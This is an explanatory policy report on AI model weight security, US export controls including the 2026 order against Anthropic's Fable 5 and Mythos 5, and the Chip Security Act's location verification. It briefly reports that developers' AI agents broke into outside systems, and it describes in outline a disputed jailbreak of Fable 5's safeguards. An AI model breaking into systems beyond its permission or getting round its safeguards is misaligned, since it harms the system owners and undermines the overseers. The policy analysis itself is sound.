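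Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights are known, and ynet found no evidence in the December report that Chinese hackers had taken OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. But RAND's government experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare.

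Companies have reported many more cases of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling their models. The copier gets an imitation of the model without access to the weights file. A cap on outgoing data does not prevent this, because the copier receives the answers as a customer.

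Developers' own AI agents are a newer concern. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all said in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems. RAND's 2024 attacker groups include only people and institutions, but an agent working on a developer's network may have an insider's access. Gekker and colleagues' specialists ranked research on attacks by AI systems on their own hosts fifth among the most cost-effective priorities.

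In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked how the companies vetted staff, whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats (Senator Banks's office, 2026). They also asked how many Chinese nationals had access to weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026), and set a deadline of 20 May.

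On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them to describe their defences and to provide data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model, and that theft by a hostile group could endanger humanity. The companies did not immediately comment to Alper, and none had answered publicly by early December.

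## Export controls on model weights, 2025 to 2026

RAND's security levels are not legally binding. The US government first tried to require some protection of weights on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. BIS dropped the rule before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the Trump administration took a different route and issued an order restricting two Anthropic models. The order raised a harder legal question because it covered people who sent the models questions but never received the weights.

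### Category 4E091

BIS put weights in a new export control category, 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The category covered a model if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations and had not published the weights. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s would need about 116 days at full speed to reach that threshold, and longer in practice because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data.

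A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, which makes the threshold easy to apply. But the operation count is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and BIS kept the power to change the threshold.

BIS limited the control to what its official summary calls "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (BIS, 2025). It exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption also had a practical reason, since nobody can contain the distribution of weights after a developer has published them.

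For closed models, the licence requirement applied to every country. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also extended US controls to weights that companies trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, by treating a data centre as a plant and the weights as its product. If a French company had trained a large enough model in Paris on Nvidia chips, it would have needed to check US law before sending the weights to another country.

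### Security conditions for data centres abroad

The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. They could store weights outside those countries without a licence if the data centre was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and followed three paragraphs of the security guidelines that BIS had written for its approved data-centre operators. The data centre itself did not need BIS approval.

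An American developer could therefore have put its model weights in a suitable data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to receive them.

BIS considered it a red flag if a cloud company rented computing power to a company based outside the allied group to train a model above the threshold. The cloud company was supposed to find out whether its customer planned to export the weights, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

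The security conditions applied only to copies that a company sent abroad. A developer that kept its weights in the United States had no new duty to protect them, although they could be stolen there too. Export law governs what crosses a border or reaches a foreign person, so it is an awkward way to impose general security requirements.

### Dropped in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

BIS gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet the three security paragraphs. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. The administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* BIS also objected that the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with countries it placed in a lower tier. These objections were mostly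 about chips, but the planned rescission also covered the control on model weights.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS promised to publish a formal notice of the repeal and issue a replacement. It did neither for 18 months. Category 4E091 stayed in the regulations, but officials had instructions not to enforce it. The November 2026 rule on rented chips repealed the category, and BIS has not replaced it with a general control on weights.

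### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. Both were unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from exploiting that ability.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the same tool BIS had used in 2022 to stop Nvidia's sales to China. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign person access anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

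The term "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people who live in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

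Business customers had a similar problem on a smaller scale. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the rule could affect people who never logged in to Claude. If a company's internal software sent staff requests to Fable 5, a licence could be required because of a single engineer on a work visa.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a BIS regulation on items that might help the military intelligence services of named countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for using the BIS regulation. But it found no precedent for using a regulation about particular countries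 to require a licence for the whole world.

### The jailbreak, as each side described it

The administration did not publish its reasons. The fullest account came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had phoned the administration on the Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

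According to Sacks, the jailbreak gave users something that could work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026).

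Before Fable 5's launch, testers including the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models because of narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

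The two accounts differ on whether the jailbreak let users do more than they already could with other models. Lutnick's letter included no technical finding that would help an outsider decide. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order, which gives reason to suspect the government's motives. But the report of a jailbreak apparently came from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success.

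### From 15 June to 1 July

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Commerce eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick's second letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days some people could use only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

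On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce lifted the controls on both models following a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 came back with additional safeguards. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US institutions, and nothing about the episode had appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*).

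OpenAI agreed to a government request without needing a letter, and on 26 June it released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation before releases, but after the Anthropic case developers had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

### Whether answering a query is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Claude a question, the weights stay in the data centre. Nobody disputes that sending the weights file to Toronto would be an export, but in his letter, Lutnick treated the conversation as an export too.

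Rozenshtein considers the weights file the clearest fit for export law. Even inside the United States, giving controlled technology to a foreign person can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If weights were a controlled technology, Anthropic might need a licence before letting an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco open the file. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on the chip controls, said on ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from this rule because of the effect on US companies.

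The effect on AI companies could be severe. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI companies were born abroad. The share who would need a licence is smaller, because many have since become citizens or permanent residents. Still, the order may have locked out some of the researchers best able to fix the flaw.

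**Access to the model.** The existing texts better support the government's critics. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal something about the technology itself. Potential access is not enough. A Claude user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS also told companies in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in the summer of 2026.

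In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein read the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. That inference is weaker than the others, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote does not settle what an older law means.

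The argument for the government is that selling access to a model begins to resemble handing over the technology if a rival can reproduce much of the model's ability by distilling its answers. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* also finds the government's case persuasive as a matter of caution, because officials who fear a leak of dangerous capability can stop it first and judge the technical merits later.

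Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which people mostly can't. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly, but BIS still excludes object code from the deemed export rule. If the chance of slow extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make every question to Claude a release.

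The analogy is good but incomplete. Distillation has become a standard industrial method, and a copier can automate it across thousands of accounts. That might justify requiring a licence for customers who send huge numbers of queries, but it does little to justify one for a person who asks Claude to check an invoice.

A narrower theory applies export controls to a model's answers, which avoids the problem of release. US rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Claude wrote instructions for building a controlled weapon component and sent them to someone abroad, the instructions could be an export, just as an engineer's email could be. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says that regulators have largely ignored this possibility.

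Under that theory, the government would regulate only dangerous answers, and a developer could comply by filtering them out. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any type of answer, and it identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, which again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

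Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, before any court had ruled on these theories. The rule on rented chips that BIS issued in November 2026 does not settle the question either, because its licence requirement applies to hardware and the computing power that a data centre sells. A future administration could send a similar letter to another developer, who would face the same choice between shutting down immediately and taking a legal risk.

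### Open weights, and where controls can still act

Publishing model weights largely removes them from export law. Technology and software that a developer has made freely available to the public generally fall outside BIS's rules, and category 4E091 also had its own exemption. The practical obstacle to controlling published weights is larger than the legal one. After a release, copies sit on thousands of computers in many countries, and the developer doesn't know who has them and cannot switch them off. An is-informed letter like Anthropic's could not stop those copies from spreading.

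A government could require developers to check who downloads a model. According to an essay on Just Security, this would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse, and foreign users could still get the weights through theft or a middleman.

US controls also have limited reach over the most popular open-weight models, because Chinese companies make many of them. The day after Anthropic's shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised that no border could cut off access. Evaluators at the US standards agency NIST judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, comparable to an American model about six months older.

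Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as evidence that denying access drives customers to China. They note that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. Most of that rise must have happened before June, so the figure does not measure the effect of the Anthropic order. OpenRouter's customers also like to switch between models and may not resemble the wider market. The order did give foreign governments a concrete reason to worry. At a summit that month, French President Macron warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage its own AI companies too.

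*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, September 2026) argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The earliest is before publication, when one known company holds all the copies. A licence requirement at that stage would work against an American developer but would raise the strongest free-speech objections.

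BIS can also limit the use of models through chips, which are physical goods it already controls. Anyone can download a large model, but running it for millions of customers takes thousands of accelerators, and training its successor takes more. Chip controls work less well against small-scale use, because a hacking group that needs only one copy of a model can run it on a few rented or second-hand machines.

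A government can also act on the business around a free model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach, in which companies give away the weights and sell the services around them, to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. Washington could put such a company on the Entity List or restrict the US cloud companies that host its models. Listing the company would hurt its next model more than its current one, and would not make it illegal for an American firm to download the weights.

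China can also restrict what its developers release. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was reportedly discussing export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) that could cover model weights and training data, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. A proposal for new export controls followed. In October, Thorbecke interpreted it in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* as a sign that Beijing wants the power to stop the flow of open models but does not want to use it yet. Since China's leading developers need Beijing's goodwill, such a rule could limit their releases more than anything Washington has tried.

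### Weights as speech

If BIS required a licence before an American could publish weights, the publisher would probably argue that the requirement violated the First Amendment right to free speech. The argument rests on a dispute from the 1990s, when the government would not let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, publish his encryption program, Snuffle, without an export licence. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein publish before the court could rule. Two other appeals courts later agreed that source code can be speech, although one of them still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

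In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others told the Commerce Department that controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment for similar reasons. Rozenshtein (2024) disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argued that people read source code to learn how a program works, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand by reading, and their main purpose is to tell a computer what to do. In his view, weights resemble object code, which courts have been reluctant to treat as speech.

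Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on a video game would, although most users can use a model online without the file. Someone might also publish weights mainly to protest regulation. The government could still win that case if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

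Advances in interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's numbers represent, may weaken the argument that weights are unreadable. Researchers already publish weights so that others can check and extend their results. But an object does not become speech because scientists study it, and a court would also have to consider that anyone can use the same file to run the model.

The June letter raised a different free-speech issue, because it restricted conversations instead of a file. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), in the newsletter Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint, meaning that the government required permission before anyone could speak. Courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Users have a stronger claim than the publisher of a weights file, because a model's answers are ordinary text that people read.

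*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech. The government could then start licensing without first resolving that question, and a court would be less likely to strike the system down later.

The Supreme Court set out the basic safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof there. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. For weights, BIS would have to publish its criteria, decide within a fixed number of days and, if it refused a licence, persuade a judge that releasing that particular model would be dangerous.

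Such a system would be slower than an is-informed letter. Its supporters have to address the risk of allowing dangerous weights to be published, which cannot be undone, whereas a wrongly refused licence can be granted later. BIS might also be unable to explain a refusal in public without teaching people how to misuse the model. A judge could examine secret evidence in private and briefly keep the weights unpublished while deciding.

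The June letter had almost none of these protections. It set no deadline for a decision and stated no criteria, and Anthropic would have had to prove its case to the department that had just shut down its models. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most BIS decisions from the usual judicial review, in which a court can overturn an agency's action as arbitrary. To win in court, a company in Anthropic's position would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

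## Checking where AI chips end up: the Chip Security Act, 2025 to 2026

BIS often doesn't know where an exported chip is, even though a chip should be easier to control than model weights, which can be in many places at once. If a buyer diverts chips, passing them to a person or country that the licence doesn't cover, BIS may never find out.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to come with a way to show that they have not reached China or another embargoed country. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill.

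### Evidence of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, values the 140,000 chips at $5 billion to $7 billion. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reported the think tank's earlier estimate of 100,000, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the assumptions. Even the low end would matter, because DeepSeek says it has only 10,000 Nvidia chips, though others put its stock at around 50,000.

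Individual cases of chip diversion are better documented than the total amount diverted. The Financial Times traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China within three months, after a stop in South-East Asian ports. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) contrasts both cases with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that there was no evidence of any diversion.

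Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment can be a handful of chips or as many as 10,000.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, in a case involving about $2.5 billion of servers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the indictment describes non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, that stood in during inspections for equipment already on its way to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm while the inspectors were there.

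### The bill in 2025 and in 2026

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill a week later. The Senate bill would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on the advanced chips that BIS controls, and on computers containing them, before export.

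On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a much-changed version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is the bill's lead sponsor in the House.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Any mechanism Commerce accepts, such as audits, attestations or location signals |
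| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| What a company must report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has suffered tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern, and evidence of tampering |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

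The 2025 bill required a company to tell BIS only if it had some evidence of diversion. The committee's version would also require it to report a chip that stopped responding to location checks, after a reasonable time to verify the chip's location or repair the mechanism.

In late June Huizenga offered a similar text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the House defence bill. Under this text, Commerce's final rule "may" include a reporting duty, whereas the committee's version required one.

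The June text sets out the permitted mechanisms in more detail:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic attestations, meaning signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company that Commerce trusts
- signals between the chip and a trusted server, which show roughly where the chip is
- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

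A US company can rely on attestations only if it keeps continuous control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. Commerce can also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Microsoft might be able to sign an attestation for its own data centre in Sweden, while a little-known operator in Malaysia might have to accept both signals and visits.

The rules would cover only chips that companies design or market for data centres. They would exclude gaming chips, ordinary central processors, chips that route network traffic, and everything inside the United States. They would also exclude manufacturers that do not design the chips, so the duties would fall on Nvidia and its customers, not TSMC.

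If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on its chosen mechanisms by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of December. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have two years to require them. Companies that broke the rules would face the same penalties as for other export control violations.

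The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average cost of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million by 2031.

### How a timing check works

The most debated mechanism relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip proves its identity with a secret key that Nvidia builds into the processor, so another machine cannot simply answer in its place.

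Suppose a chip's licensed location is Singapore, and a landmark there gets its reply after 12 milliseconds. The message spent at most 6 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,200 kilometres of the landmark. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or western Indonesia, but it isn't in China.

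An owner can delay a chip's response but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so adding delay cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore.

Slow replies are harder to interpret. A reply after 30 milliseconds means the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes Shenzhen, but the chip could also be in a Singapore data centre with a congested network. The server can send repeated requests, and the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on distance because congestion varies. If every reply is slow, the possible area is suspiciously wide. Mulligan notes that it might span the whole globe, which would itself be a reason for BIS to investigate.

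The round-trip time to each landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle around that landmark, and several landmarks narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap. Cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay, so each circle's radius is always greater than the chip's actual distance from the landmark. Every extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometres to the radius.

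CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. A single server could do that only if it got a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so it would have to be close to the chip. Most licences don't need such precision, but a licence for Hanoi, for example, would, because the city is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a local server within a millisecond or so.

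Satellite positioning would be simpler, but the signals don't reliably get through data centre walls, and a smuggler can fake them. The timing method doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

The method does not work on a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it reveals little about where chips are while they are in transit or in a warehouse, when much of the smuggling happens. BIS or the seller would have to notice that a chip had never come online and work out whether it was in China or still in its box.

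### Trials on real chips and the likely cost

Developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using landmark servers rented from Google's cloud service. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a later test on a rented cloud accelerator. The software checked the reply times against the chip's true location and 11 false ones around the world. It accepted the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but could not rule out the other two.

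The same test found a problem with the measuring stations used as reference points. One of the 169 stations that responded got a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered location. Its operator had presumably registered it in the wrong place. The software discarded that station because its result conflicted with the others. A national system would need stations with verified locations.

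Nobody in this test was trying to hide the chip, so it is uncertain how well the method would work against determined smugglers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists several open questions, including how accurate the estimates would be around embargoed countries, how to limit false alarms that disrupt honest customers, and whether the system could handle millions of chips.

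Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks the accelerators in its data centres in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet owns those chips and has no reason to evade its own tracking, so its experience is weak evidence of how well tracking would work against smugglers.

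IAPS researchers estimated that the necessary software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million and take as little as six months. They estimated that worldwide coverage would require 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By CAIS Action Fund's figures, one smuggled chip is worth more than it costs to run a landmark server for a year.

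### The Clipper chip and the risk of new flaws

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposed the 2025 bill, argued that a location feature would give hackers another way into a chip. The same chips run in American military systems, hospitals and power companies, so a flaw in the feature could expose the chips' locations or let an attacker disable them.

The group compared the plan to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for law enforcement to read the encrypted messages. Officials repeatedly said the chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

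CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip was meant for reading people's communications, while location software would have no access to a customer's data. The software would use a channel that Nvidia chips already have for proving their identity to cloud customers, and it would need no new hardware. This is a good answer on privacy, but adding software that responds to outside messages would still carry a general risk, even though the software would be small and the channel already exists.

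Fear of a kill switch, a way to turn off a chip remotely, had more basis in 2025 than it does now. The original bill would have required Commerce to study ways to change how a smuggled chip functions. The June 2026 text drops that requirement. It also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a limit on where a chip will work) or anything else that might hinder a chip's functions or meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity.

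This wording is weaker than an explicit ban, which is what CAIS Action Fund calls it. The act would not order Commerce to demand a kill switch, but it would leave the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, has said he wants to go further. He told Reuters in 2025 that he planned rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Opponents therefore have some reason to see location checks as a first step towards such controls.

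### Whether chipmakers can do it

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, joined TechNet and other trade groups in asking the House committee for a full technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026, the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, says he privately discussed the technical details of chip tracking with Nvidia's representatives and that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster supports the bill, so his recollection alone would not settle the matter.

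Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. In 2025 the company acknowledged that software to report a chip's location was technically feasible. That December it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Fleet Intelligence can provide location records for US government audits.

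This largely answers the claim that the basic technology is infeasible, but it does not show that the technology works against a customer who wants to deceive Nvidia. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. The trade groups' demand for proof at global scale is harder to meet, because the system would have to be deployed globally first.

Some data centres have no outside network connection for security reasons, so a remote server cannot reach their chips. The 2026 versions therefore accept audits and attestations as alternatives.

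### Lost sales and foreign distrust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also warned that the mechanisms could require extra components, consume power and slow the chips down. Foreign buyers might then choose Huawei. These drawbacks would be serious for a hardware mechanism, but less so for a software check that occasionally sends a short message. The June 2026 text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to mandate location verification that requires physical changes to a chip.

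Supporters think the checks could increase exports. If BIS can't trace chips, its main defence against diversion is to restrict sales to whole countries, as it did with Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026. A Malaysian company that could prove where its chips were would have a better case for buying more.

The bill doesn't guarantee this bargain. The June text only requires Commerce to include any recommendations for looser controls in its reports to Congress. The bill does give the industry some protection by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Commerce would first have to find that the waiver served national security and that its other export powers had not dealt with foreign competition. It would also have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

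Foreign distrust is harder to measure. China's regulator raised location tracking when it questioned Nvidia in 2025, but its objections are not a strong argument against a measure meant to keep chips out of China. Governments in the Gulf or South-East Asia, which the United States wants as customers, could share some of those worries.

CAIS Action Fund says these governments have little to fear, because companies would hold the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion to the US authorities. But both the 2025 bill and the June 2026 text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. A country buying thousands of accelerators for its own government could reasonably object to Washington holding such a list. The June text at least requires Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries with strict privacy or data-localisation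 laws.

### Inspections that smugglers can prepare for

Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An operator that knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason.

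The Super Micro allegations support this concern. If the indictment is right, inspectors saw the right number of machines with the right labels, but the machines were fake. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them against names submitted in advance, check the labels for tampering, and physically test whether the equipment works. Video inspections cost less, but an operator could stage them or generate the footage with AI.

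The bill does not prevent Commerce from requiring short-notice visits when it writes the rules, but finding enough people to make them is difficult. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using timing checks as a continuous first test, video when something looks wrong, and visits for the riskiest cases. BIS could also accredit private auditors, or ask a customer at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip, which would be hard to do if the chip were in China. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt this would fully close its resource gap.

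Rehman also complains that the act might not lead to stronger mechanisms until four years after it becomes law, while AI is moving much faster than that. The deadlines are upper limits, though, so Commerce could act sooner.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. For a chip in a Singapore data centre, the check would give the same result whether the chip was serving Google's customers or a shell company that trains models for a Chinese developer. Identifying the user requires checks on the customer, such as those in the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

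### Where the bill stands

Congress has considered two related bills alongside the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would have US officials negotiate with allies to limit sales of chipmaking tools to China, and then apply US controls to foreign toolmakers such as ASML.

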